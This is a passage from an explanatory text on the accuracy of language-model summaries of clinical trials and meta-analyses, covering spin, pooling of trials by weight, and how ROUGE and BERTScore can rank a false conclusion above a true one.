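A more useful test of a trial summary than tense is whether restoring the missing limits would change a reader's decision. Omitting "within 90 days" from the enoxaparin sentence probably wouldn't change a decision. But a doctor choosing between dulaglutide and another drug needs to know that the trial compared dulaglutide only with placebo.

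### When the trial's own authors overstate

So far this section has judged summaries against their source, but researchers overstate their own trial findings too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three groups of spin. Researchers may report results misleadingly, for instance by omitting a disappointing outcome, draw conclusions that their results do not justify, or overgeneralise a finding to patients they did not study. Manual checks have found spin in 47–71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, the most common kind was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

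For example, researchers compared two treatments in 400 patients with advanced breast cancer, with time until the disease progressed as the primary outcome. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92 in favour of treatment A, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 (p = 0.43). The researchers nevertheless concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other treatment, with results "slightly favoring" it.

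Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured how spin affects clinicians, using 30 spun abstracts from cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and hid the drug names in both versions. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read a spun abstract gave an average of 3.6 and the others 2.9, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference is 0.71 points, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be very small. Clinicians also rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous,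 which suggests that some of them noticed the spin.

Spin may sway patients more than clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (Boutron, 2019) tested news stories on patients and their caregivers. For stories about large randomised trials, readers rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without. The clinicians read different texts, so this gap can't be compared directly with their 0.71.

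### Models and spun abstracts

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models the same 30 pairs of abstracts and the questions the clinicians had answered. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to small models with extra training on medical text. On average, they rated a treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher after the spun version than after the neutral one, and every model had a larger gap than the clinicians' 0.71. All of them ran at temperature 0 or its equivalent, so the setting that reduced overgeneralisation did not stop spin from raising their ratings.

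Many of the models could recognise spin when asked about it directly. On average they classed 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right. The six models that detected spin best were still generally swayed by it more than the clinicians were when rating the treatment.

The gap of 3.38 probably overstates how much tone affects the models, because the paired abstracts also differ in content. In the breast cancer pair, the neutral version omits some favourable secondary results and adds the death rates, which were similar in the two groups. It also concludes that treatment A "was not more effective", which is too strong when the confidence interval includes a 26% lower rate of progression. A model that follows the wording of both abstracts will therefore rate the treatment too high after one and too low after the other. But the clinicians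 read the same pairs, so the finding that the models were more sensitive still holds.

The spin also carried over into summaries when each model rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old. Given a spun abstract about childhood leukaemia, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but also that girls on treatment A "did better than boys" and that the treatment was "a good thing for survival". Given the neutral version, it wrote that treatment A "wasn't better than the regular medicine". The first summary contradicts itself, and a parent could easily remember only the claim that the treatment helped survival.

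To measure this across all the summaries, the researchers had three models rate the treatments from the plain-language versions alone. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin, depending on the model. The gaps were similar for the abstracts themselves, so the summaries passed the spin on, but it is unclear whether they added to it. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, and the rating models were themselves susceptible to spin.

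Yun and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin cut the average gap in benefit ratings from 3.38 to 1.94. When the label came from the model's own earlier judgement, the gap was 2.59. The gap was smallest, at 1.14, when a single prompt asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then to rate the treatment, with more scepticism if it did. One small model overcorrected and rated the spun versions lower than the neutral ones.

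In a second test, the researchers used 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. Initially, the models were swayed by 1.99 points, less than in the first test. Correct labels reduced this to 1.05, but the models' own labels did not help (2.00), and the combined prompt helped less than in the first test. The researchers tried these prompts only on ratings, so it is not yet known whether they would make a model write a less misleading summary.

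Giving a model more of the abstract also helps. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked GPT-o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. It was right for 92% of the trials when it saw only the abstract's conclusion and for 97% when it also saw the methods and results. The model judged ten failed trials successful from the conclusion alone but unsuccessful from the full abstract. In six of these, the conclusion omitted the primary outcome. Two of the other errors were unrelated to spin, because the model had mistaken the comparison arm for the new treatment.

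### Why checking against the abstract is not enough

Suppose a model summarises the breast cancer trial as "Treatment A is at least as effective as comparator B." A checker who compares this with the abstract will find almost the same sentence there and pass the summary. The summary is still factually incorrect, because it repeats the abstract's overstatement and the trial did not show that treatment A was at least as good. To catch the error, the checker has to look at the hazard ratio and its confidence interval, which the abstract also includes.

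Other abstracts don't contain the numbers a checker would need. If an abstract leaves out a disappointing primary outcome and reports a better one instead, every sentence in the summary may match the abstract and still give the wrong impression. The full article can contain spin too. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reviewed 93 trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts.

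Source papers may also be growing less cautious as scientists use language models to write them. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in abstracts after language models came into wide use. The study does not extend this finding to other fields, and medical journals have stricter conventions.

A better safeguard is to compare the outcome that the researchers chose in advance with the one they reported. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on 2,496 pairs of outcomes, such as a planned "pain severity and knee range of motion" reported only as "pain". A majority vote of three models was right for 90% of the pairs. By the published figures, it flagged about 93% of the mismatches but also about a fifth of the pairs that matched. The models were given each pair, whereas a checker working from a real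 article would first have to find both outcomes in the text.

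## What goes wrong when a model combines several trials

The trials a model summarises may disagree, and the right conclusion may appear in none of them. A trial of 8,000 people is much stronger evidence than a trial of 200, and a badly run trial should count for less than its size suggests. Reviewers calculate how much weight to give each trial and judge how far to trust it. A model that writes a conclusion straight from the abstracts has to do both while generating the text.

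### Three small positive trials and one large null trial

Suppose four trials compare drug B with placebo and record how many patients return to hospital within six months.

| Trial | Patients per group | Readmitted, drug B | Readmitted, placebo | Difference (points) | p-value | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15% | 30% | −15 | 0.010 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 14% | 27% | −13 | 0.021 | 2.7% |
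| 3 | 150 | 16% | 26% | −10 | 0.032 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 1.00 | 90.9% |

Drug B significantly reduced readmission in three of the four trials, so a writer who counts trials will conclude that it works. The unweighted average of the four differences, 9.5 points, gives the same impression.

Reviewers instead weight each trial by its precision. The standard error (SE) measures how much a trial's result would vary by chance if researchers repeated it. For a difference between two percentages, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n patients each:

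SE² = p₁(100 − p₁)/n + p₂(100 − p₂)/n

In trial 1 this comes to 15 × 85/100 + 30 × 70/100 = 33.75, and in trial 4 to 2 × 25 × 75/4,000 = 0.94. A trial's weight is 1/SE², which is 0.030 for trial 1 and 1.067 for trial 4, about 36 times as much. The pooled reduction is the weighted average:

(0.030 × 15 + 0.031 × 13 + 0.046 × 10 + 1.067 × 0) / (0.030 + 0.031 + 0.046 + 1.067) = 1.1 points

The standard error of this average is 1/√1.174, or 0.92. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 2.9 points fewer readmissions to 0.7 points more, so the trials together show no clear benefit.

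This calculation, the fixed-effect method, assumes that all four trials estimate the same true effect. These trials disagree by more than chance would easily explain, so many reviewers would choose a random-effects method, which lets the true effect differ between trials. It adds an estimate of that variation (here about 60) to every trial's SE², which evens out the weights. Trial 4's weight falls from 91% to 33%, and the pooled reduction becomes 8.4 points, with an interval from 17.2 fewer readmissions to 0.3 more. There is still no clear benefit, but the estimate is very different, and these calculations don't show which one is closer to the truth. A reviewer would want to know why the small trials did so much better. Perhaps their patients were sicker, or other small trials had disappointing results that nobody published.

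*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Cochrane analysis that combined two trials of a cholera vaccine. One trial, with about 64,000 people, found a risk ratio of 0.24, and the other, with about 104,500, found 0.55. The larger trial had slightly less weight (49.2%) because its estimate was less precise. The pooled risk ratio was 0.36, which neither trial reported.

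### Shuffling and removing trials

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether models do anything like this weighing when they write. They used about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 trials, and models ranging from small fine-tuned summarisers to GPT-4. They classified thousands of conclusions with RobotReviewer, a program that detects whether a text reports a significant effect, and compared each result with the review's own meta-analysis.

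RobotReviewer is a crude measure of accuracy. Even on the conclusions that Cochrane authors wrote, its verdict matched the meta-analysis only 69% of the time. In one review, the authors wrote that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" in children with migraine, and the pooled result was significant, but the program classified the sentence as reporting no significant difference. Only about a third of the reviews report a significant effect, so a program that always answered "not significant" would also be right about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4's summaries matched the meta-analysis 64% of the time and the other models' between 55% and 71%, but these scores provide little evidence about which model is better. The tests in which the researchers changed the inputs are more informative, because they compare each model with itself.

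One test changed only the order of the trials, which should not affect the conclusion. The researchers shuffled each set of trials 100 times (10 for GPT-4, to save money) and generated a summary each time. Some models' summaries of the same trials switched between reporting a significant effect and reporting none. GPT-4 was more consistent than most.

The other test removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence until the pooled result of the rest should flip, from significant to not significant or the reverse. GPT-4's verdicts matched the new result 53% of the time. The models' verdicts also became less consistent, so the models may have detected the change without adjusting their conclusions. The researchers suggest that models may also have memorised some of the published conclusions, which would make them slow to respond when the evidence changes. A parallel test on film reviews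 showed the problem more plainly. As the researchers deleted more of the positive or negative reviews, the summaries tended to stay much the same and then swing sharply, when they should have shifted gradually.

DeYoung and colleagues then proposed having a model write five different drafts while a separate program works out what the verdict should be. The system keeps the most probable draft that matches that verdict, or gives no summary if none does. This worked well for film reviews, where the right verdict is roughly the share of positive reviews. For trials, the program took a majority vote of the individual results, which is the mistake in the drug B example. Three of those four trials are significant, so the system would choose a draft that says the drug works and reject a correct one.

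The remedy also withheld summaries for 9% to 45% of reviews, depending on the model. GPT-4 had the highest rate, and its accuracy on the remaining reviews did not improve. Even when the researchers supplied the true verdict from the meta-analysis, none of GPT-4's five drafts matched it for 41% of the reviews. Some of those mismatches are probably RobotReviewer's mistakes.

### GPT-3 on one trial and on many

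The clearest early comparison of the two tasks is *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023). Three people with medical training rated GPT-3's summaries of 100 single trials, and three others rated its conclusions for 50 Cochrane reviews.

GPT-3's single-trial summaries were mostly accurate, and omissions were more common than errors. Most of its multi-trial conclusions also followed from the text it had received, but more than half disagreed with the Cochrane authors' conclusions. GPT-3 reported a benefit in most of its conclusions, while the Cochrane authors were more cautious.

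The set-up may explain part of this. Many sets of abstracts were too long for GPT-3, so the researchers had it summarise each trial separately and then draw a conclusion from the summaries. In the single-trial test, 41 of the 100 technical summaries left out the number of patients. If the intermediate summaries left it out as often, GPT-3 frequently could not tell large trials from small ones. In more than 70% of its summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences also closely matched sentences in the input. A sentence copied from one trial can be accurate for that trial but wrong as a conclusion about all the trials.

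The Cochrane authors also had more information than GPT-3, because they had read the full papers and judged the risk of bias in each trial. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from missing information and would have remained even if GPT-3 had weighed its inputs perfectly.

### Can models match the reviewers' verdicts?

Polzak and colleagues turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, such as whether fatigue is higher, lower or the same on one treatment compared with another. Models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The researchers kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. They gave the models the studies that the reviewers had used, as full text where it was openly available and otherwise as abstracts.

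The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported, so a study it misread counted as disagreeing.

Models also make mistakes when there are no conflicting studies to reconcile. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of studies, and no model reached 60% on questions based on a single study. One such question asked whether daily testing of pupils exposed to COVID-19 led to more infections than ten days of isolation at home. All 24 models got it wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", using the result for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain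 because the confidence interval was wide and many schools had missing test data. The full article given to the models showed both problems.

Models chose "uncertain effect" too rarely, and often answered "no difference" instead. Telling them to grade each study's strength before answering did not solve this, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by almost 20%.

The answer key also loses distinctions that a careful conclusion needs, because the annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference" and "may reduce" as "lower". In one question about fluid collections after surgery, DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", citing conflicting signals in one trial and no significant difference in the other. This was marked wrong because the key listed "no difference", though it is not obviously a worse reading of the abstracts.

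### Tests from 2026

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the included studies. Three language models compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 3.17. It scored 2.90 when given only the title of the meta-analysis and prompted to reason in steps. Much of its score therefore came from what it had learned in training and not from the trials. It had also helped choose the 81 meta-analyses by judging which conclusions could be inferred from the abstracts, which may have favoured it.

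When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in every abstract, scores fell to about 1 because the models wrote fluent conclusions from the false evidence. The researchers call this a serious vulnerability, but a faithful summariser should follow its sources, and Windisch counted the same behaviour as a success in a test of cancer abstracts. If every source has changed in the same direction, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

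*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested agents that search the literature themselves. Its 65 questions came from 50 Cochrane reviews first published between July and October 2026. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its direction of effect, estimate, certainty, harms and citations. When four open-weight models could find the review, they averaged between 0.839 and 0.895. They retrieved only about 4% to 6% of the studies the reviews cited, so a high score mostly meant that an agent had found and reported the reviewers' conclusion.

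When Gumus hid the reviews and cut off the search at each review's own search date, the averages fell to between 0.320 and 0.570. Part of the drop was unrelated to weighing evidence, because the agent ran out of messages before answering in 43 of 160 runs. Doubling the message limit raised two models' scores by about 0.29 on the affected questions, but most of the gap remained. A perfect score may be impossible in this condition, because the earlier abstracts do not always contain enough information to rebuild a pooled estimate and a certainty grade. Physicians have not yet checked the scores, and Gumus did not test the leading commercial models.

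### Letting software do the arithmetic

In newer systems, the language model finds the numbers in each trial report, statistical software weights and pools them, and a model or a template then writes the sentence. For an outcome such as readmission, the software needs the number of patients and the number of events in each group, which makes four numbers per trial. Drug B's trials would supply 16 numbers, and the software would give the same pooled result every time, whatever the order of the trials.

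*AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that draws forest plots, the standard charts that show each trial's effect and the pooled effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the papers, and a standard R package does the pooling. On 32 plots from 18 Cochrane reviews, the system extracted the data with about 83% accuracy on its own. When clinical experts corrected its output, accuracy rose to 90.2% and the work took 30 minutes on average. Working by hand, the experts took 70 minutes and reached only 45.8%. That is surprisingly low for specialists, and there were only four of them, so the comparison with people is weak.

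*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts trial data but does not pool it. The system fills in a table of 133 items for each prostate cancer trial and gives the source page for every value. A separate step rereads that page and works out its own answer before comparing the two. Two of the system's agents read each paper in different ways, and a person checks the items on which they disagree or which the rereading does not confirm. Correcting every error among these items, which make up 15.6% of the total, would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%.

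The rereading step reproduced 98.9% of the values, although only 91.7% of the table was right. Two readings by the same underlying model can evidently agree on a wrong answer. Human extraction is also imperfect. Ahuja and colleagues cite an audit of published meta-analyses in which auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials.

### Where the errors move

Average extraction accuracy doesn't show whether the pooled result is right, because that depends on which trial contains the error. Suppose a model reads 25 readmissions instead of 15 in the drug group of trial 1. The fixed-effect pooled reduction for drug B changes only from 1.1 to 0.9 points. If the model reads 900 instead of 1,000 in trial 4, the reduction becomes 3.4 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 5.1, and a drug with no clear benefit appears to work. A person with time to check only one trial should check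 the one with the most weight.

A model can also copy a number correctly from the wrong place. A trial may report readmission at 30 days and at six months, for everyone assigned to the drug and for those who kept taking it. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels every result with its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis, so that later steps can't mix them up. Models interpret the text, and programs do the calculations and check the sources. The system's F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong results, was 86.3% for delivering complete results. It scored 77.0% on seven cases run through the later stages without correction in between, almost 10 points more than the best alternative. The researchers also traced mistakes through the outputs of three systems and found that a mismatched result could change the statistics and then the final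 report.

*meta-pipe* (2026) describes another system of this type and acknowledges that the system cannot reliably extract data from figures, supplementary files or complex tables that run over several pages. The model assigns confidence scores to its own extractions, but nobody has calibrated them.

The choice of trials can matter even more. If the search for trials of drug B misses trial 4, the software pools the other three correctly but reaches a badly wrong conclusion, reporting 12.3 points fewer readmissions with an interval from 6.3 to 18.3. A trial on the right topic must also have the right comparison and follow-up period to belong in the analysis. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, built a test from 422 published meta-analyses and a library of about 140,000 articles, including many that look relevant but are ineligible. They found that a system that retrieves more of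 the right articles does not necessarily select the right ones afterwards.

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the selection of studies can matter, although its main test was about persuasion, not medicine. The system searched for studies of whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages do, and pooled the results. It found five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis and added three others: one newer than the published search, one preprint from a site the original reviewers had not searched, and one included by mistake. The pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the models (interval 0.059 to 0.226), compared with the published estimate of 0.020.

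The researchers call the two estimates broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work. But a writer would summarize the first as "language models are more persuasive" and the second as "there is little difference". The researchers attribute the discrepancy mainly to the search. Extraction may also have contributed, since the effect sizes for the seven results in both analyses were only moderately correlated (r = 0.69).

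A summary can report a correct pooled result too confidently. In 639 of the answers that Gumus collected, the agent had read the Cochrane review itself, but 114 of these (18%) still worded the effect more strongly than its certainty allowed. In a typical case, the agent described the evidence as low-certainty and then stated without qualification that the treatment "makes little or no difference". Physicians may decide that some of these plain statements are acceptable. A program could add "may" or "probably" automatically based on the certainty grade, but a person or program must first assign that grade. Xie and colleagues found that MetaRigor agreed with the reference on 80.2% of the separate judgements that go into the grade.

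## What ROUGE computes, and how a false conclusion can outscore a true one

Shieh and colleagues held out 2,479 trial abstracts to compare their models. To score that many conclusions quickly, they used ROUGE, as most summarisation researchers do.

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 as a software package for evaluating summaries, and meant its scores to stand in for human judges. The setting was the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of contests in which many systems summarised the same news articles and people wrote summaries for comparison. Most of the systems copied whole sentences from the articles, so they might choose unimportant sentences but seldom contradicted the article. It was therefore reasonable to rank them by how much of the human summary they recovered. A language model that composes its own sentences can recover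 nearly every word of the human summary and still report the opposite result.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE.

### Three ways of counting overlap

ROUGE-1 counts single words. A word counts as shared as often as it occurs in both texts, so if the reference summary has "of" twice and the generated conclusion has it once, that makes one match. Three figures follow:

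precision = shared words / words in the generated conclusion

recall = shared words / words in the reference summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the generated conclusion contains words the reference lacks, and recall falls when the conclusion omits words in the reference. F1 combines the two and equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of both texts.

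ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words. A text of 18 words has 17 such pairs. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words in the ROUGE-1 formulas with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Most papers now report the F1 of all three, often multiplied by 100. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* points out that nobody chose this trio on the basis of evidence. From 2005, the contests used recall on ROUGE-2 and on a variant that also counts pairs of words with up to four other words between them.

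### The oxcarbazepine trial, word by word

The trial of oxcarbazepine (OXC) against agitation in dementia, described earlier, found no significant difference on any outcome. GPT-2 wrote two conclusions for it, one that the raters accepted as true and one false. The table splits both conclusions and the human-written reference into three parts.

| Part | Reference (18 words) | True conclusion (20 words) | False conclusion (19 words) |
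|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | This study found no significant effect of OXC | OXC was not effective | This study suggests that OXC is effective |
| Middle | in treatment of agitation and aggression in patients with | in the treatment of agitation and aggression in patients with | in the treatment of agitation and aggression in patients with |
| End | dementia | Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia or both | Alzheimer's disease |

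All nine words in the middle of the reference appear in both conclusions. The true conclusion also shares "OXC" and "dementia" with the reference, for a total of 11 words, and the false one shares "This", "study" and "OXC", for a total of 12. The false conclusion therefore has a ROUGE-1 precision of 12/19 and a recall of 12/18, compared with 11/20 and 11/18 for the true one. It also shares more word pairs with the reference, 8 against 7. The shared words come in the same order in each text, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1.

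| F1 | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The word "This" raised the false conclusion's score, but the researchers had given it to the model as a hint, and they left hint words out of their own scoring. Without "This", the false conclusion has 18 words and 11 matches, and its ROUGE-1 is 0.61, still above the true one's 0.58.

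ROUGE does not match the "not" in the true conclusion with the "no" in the reference, so "not" lowers precision. Deleting it would make the sentence claim that OXC *was* effective, but would raise ROUGE-1 from 0.579 to 0.595.

A sentence with no result in it does about as well. The abstract's opening sentence says the trial's purpose was to evaluate OXC for agitation and aggression in these patients. It shares 12 of its 23 words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.585, and it narrowly beats the true conclusion on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as well. A model can thus get most of the available score by restating the trial's purpose without using its results. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on the results sections alone, its average ROUGE-1 (on a 100-point scale) fell from 30.3 to 24.2, and they concluded that the model needs the background and objective to understand the trial. That may be so,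 but those sections also supply much of the phrasing that authors reuse in their conclusions, which may also help explain the drop.

ROUGE also fails to track correctness in two other trials from the earlier sections. For varenicline, the false conclusion about general craving has a ROUGE-1 of 0.26, while the correct one about cue-specific craving has only 0.21. For theophylline, the true conclusion scores higher, 0.38 to 0.31, but only because of its opening phrase. Both conclusions share the same ten words with the reference, such as "adenosine" and "patients", and the opening phrase adds five more, including "the", "of" and "this". Beyond those ten, the false conclusion matches only "not", which the reference uses in saying that doctors do not understand the arrhythmia's mechanism well. The false conclusion therefore gets credit for the word that makes it false. Without its opening phrase,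 the true conclusion would have scored 0.28, below the false one's 0.31.

The researchers picked these trials to illustrate particular successes and failures, so the examples can't show how often ROUGE ranks a false conclusion above a true one.

### Deleting one word

Editing a reference by hand is the simplest way to show that ROUGE can miss a false conclusion. Deleting "no" from the 18-word reference for the OXC trial makes it report a significant effect, the opposite of what the trial found. All 17 remaining words still match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are 0.97 and ROUGE-2 is 0.91. Replacing "no" with "a", which repairs the grammar, gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.94.

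The conclusion "Oxcarbazepine did not significantly reduce agitated or aggressive behaviour among people who have dementia" is correct but worded differently from the reference. The two share only the word "dementia", so its ROUGE-1 is 0.06.

This happens because ROUGE gives every word the same weight. One wrong word in an 18-word conclusion lowers the score by about one-eighteenth, whether it is "no", a dose or "the". The penalty shrinks as the conclusion gets longer. Replacing one word leaves ROUGE-1 at 0.98 in a conclusion of 41 words, the average length in this dataset, and at 0.99 in one of 75 words, the average for Cochrane reviews. For the same reason, "not" counted for little in training.

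### Order

ROUGE-1 does not account for word order. "Drug A reduced readmission more than placebo" and "Placebo reduced readmission more than drug A" contain the same seven words, so one scores a perfect 1.0 against the other. The swap lowers ROUGE-2 to 0.67 and ROUGE-L to 0.57.

But their scores also fall for harmless rearrangements. "With drug A, fewer patients returned to hospital within six months" means the same as "Within six months, fewer patients returned to hospital with drug A". ROUGE-L for this pair is 0.45, lower than for the pair with opposite meanings. ROUGE-2 ranks the two pairs correctly, giving the harmless change 0.80. But it only measures how many pairs of neighbouring words the sentences share, and a reversal of meaning that moves few words will leave most of them intact.

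### One reference, and no source

ROUGE compares the generated conclusion with the reference summary and does not use the abstract. A conclusion is therefore not penalized for contradicting the abstract, and support from the abstract helps its score only if it also uses the reference's words.

The score therefore depends on the wording of a single reference conclusion. In the theophylline trial, the reference adds that the arrhythmia is "probably multifactorial", a phrase that a model could only match by guessing because it appears nowhere in the input text. The reference also describes theophylline by its action on a receptor and never names it, so a generated conclusion that names the treatment, as any useful one should, gets lower precision.

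ROUGE can compare a summary with several references, which makes it more likely that one of them words the finding the way the model did. The organizers of the news contests could commission extra summaries. A trial abstract has only one conclusion, and a Cochrane review has only one set of authors' conclusions, so researchers who use these ready-made references lose that protection. They could pay clinicians to write more, but the method would lose the low cost that made it attractive.

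Length also affects the score. Without a hint, GPT-2 wrote conclusions averaging 19 words. Even if a conclusion of that length consisted entirely of words from a 41-word reference, its ROUGE-1 would be only 0.63. A short, accurate conclusion is therefore at a disadvantage against a longer one padded with likely phrases.

Comparing a conclusion with its source does not catch every problem, even when the model copies. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) describes a system that builds clinical summaries from sentences copied from the source. Because of this copying, it had perfect scores on an automated check of source support, but it scored much lower on handling negation and covering the findings, particularly on hospital notes. These checks are automated proxies that no clinical expert has validated.

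### The same pattern in radiology

In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test on chest X-ray reports. They had a language model rewrite real reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as a location, a size or a negation. Some changes were dangerous, such as rewriting "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as "Pneumothorax is present". Others were harmless, such as rewording a statement that there was no fluid around the lung. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs.

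ROUGE-L averaged 87.9 out of 100 for the rewrites with dangerous errors and 66.0 for the harmless rewrites. For negation alone, with ten pairs of each kind, the averages were 88.7 and 46.6.

Much of this gap comes from the test's design. The researchers kept most of the surrounding report in the dangerous pairs, so that the error would be the main difference, and deliberately cut it in many of the harmless ones. The test was therefore built to be hard, and it does not estimate how often the ranking goes wrong in practice. However, the dangerous pairs do resemble a typical mistake in trial conclusions, where the drug and the patients are right but the result is wrong.

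In a smaller test, the researchers sorted rewrites of four reports by the severity of their errors. Every metric they tried, including some made for radiology, scored reports with one dangerous error higher than reports with minor, harmless errors. They attributed this to the minor errors changing more of the text.

Metrics can also influence models when they are used in training. Shieh and colleagues mention an earlier summariser trained with ROUGE-L as the reward. A model trained this way learns to increase its overlap with the reference summary, and the OXC example shows that stating the result correctly may not increase that overlap.

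### Packages and settings

The ROUGE score for a pair of texts can depend on whether the program counts "Alzheimer's" as one word or two, whether it reduces words to their stems and whether it discards common words. The table shows how some of these choices affect ROUGE-1 in the OXC example.

| Setting | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Hint word removed from the false conclusion | 0.58 | 0.61 |
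| Stemming | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Common words removed | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Stemming cuts "effective" and "effect" down to the same stem, so both conclusions gain a match, and the false one stays ahead.

Removing common words, or stop words, gives the true and false conclusions the same score, but it is the worst setting for trials because it can delete negations. The English stop-word lists in NLTK and scikit-learn, two widely used Python toolkits, include both "no" and "not". With the NLTK list, "OXC was effective" and "OXC was not effective" become the same text before scoring, and the reference with its "no" deleted scores a perfect 1.0. The NLTK list also includes "more" but not "less".

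Papers often don't report these choices. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about scientific citations, reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points out of 100, because one package stems words by default and the other does not. For comparison, GPT-2 and the older pointer-generator network differed by 3.2 points of ROUGE-1 when neither had a hint. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore come from their software. Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications for *Rogue Scores* (2023) and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their ROUGE scores, and that thousands of papers used packages with defects that produce incorrect scores.

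None of this touches the main problem. A perfectly documented ROUGE score still gives 0.97 to the sentence without "no".

### BERTScore: matching words by meaning

If exact matching is the problem, a natural remedy is to compare meanings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". Exact matching scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

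BERTScore instead runs both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Tokens used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures this, and is 1 when they point the same way. The score then takes three steps:

1. For each token in the reference, find the most similar token in the generated text. The average of these similarities is recall.
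2. For each token in the generated text, find the most similar token in the reference. The average is precision.
3. Combine the two into F1, as in ROUGE.

Under this method "imported" can match "foreign", and the correct paraphrase of the OXC conclusion would no longer score close to zero.

BERTScore, however, barely penalises the deleted "no", because it still averages over tokens. If 17 of the 18 reference tokens match perfectly and "no" scores only 0.5, recall is 0.97, the same as the ROUGE-1 score. In practice the vectors of the neighbouring words would also shift a little, since they depend on context, but the average would remain high.

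One optional setting, inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight, on the reasonable assumption that they carry more information. The weight is minus the natural logarithm of the share of references that contain the word. If "not" appeared in 40% of trial conclusions and a drug's name in 0.1%, their weights would be 0.9 and 6.9. This helps to catch a wrong drug, but it reduces the penalty for a missing "not" even further. A second optional setting, rescaling, adjusts for the fairly high raw scores that even unrelated sentences get, so that random pairs of sentences score about 0. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change any ranking.

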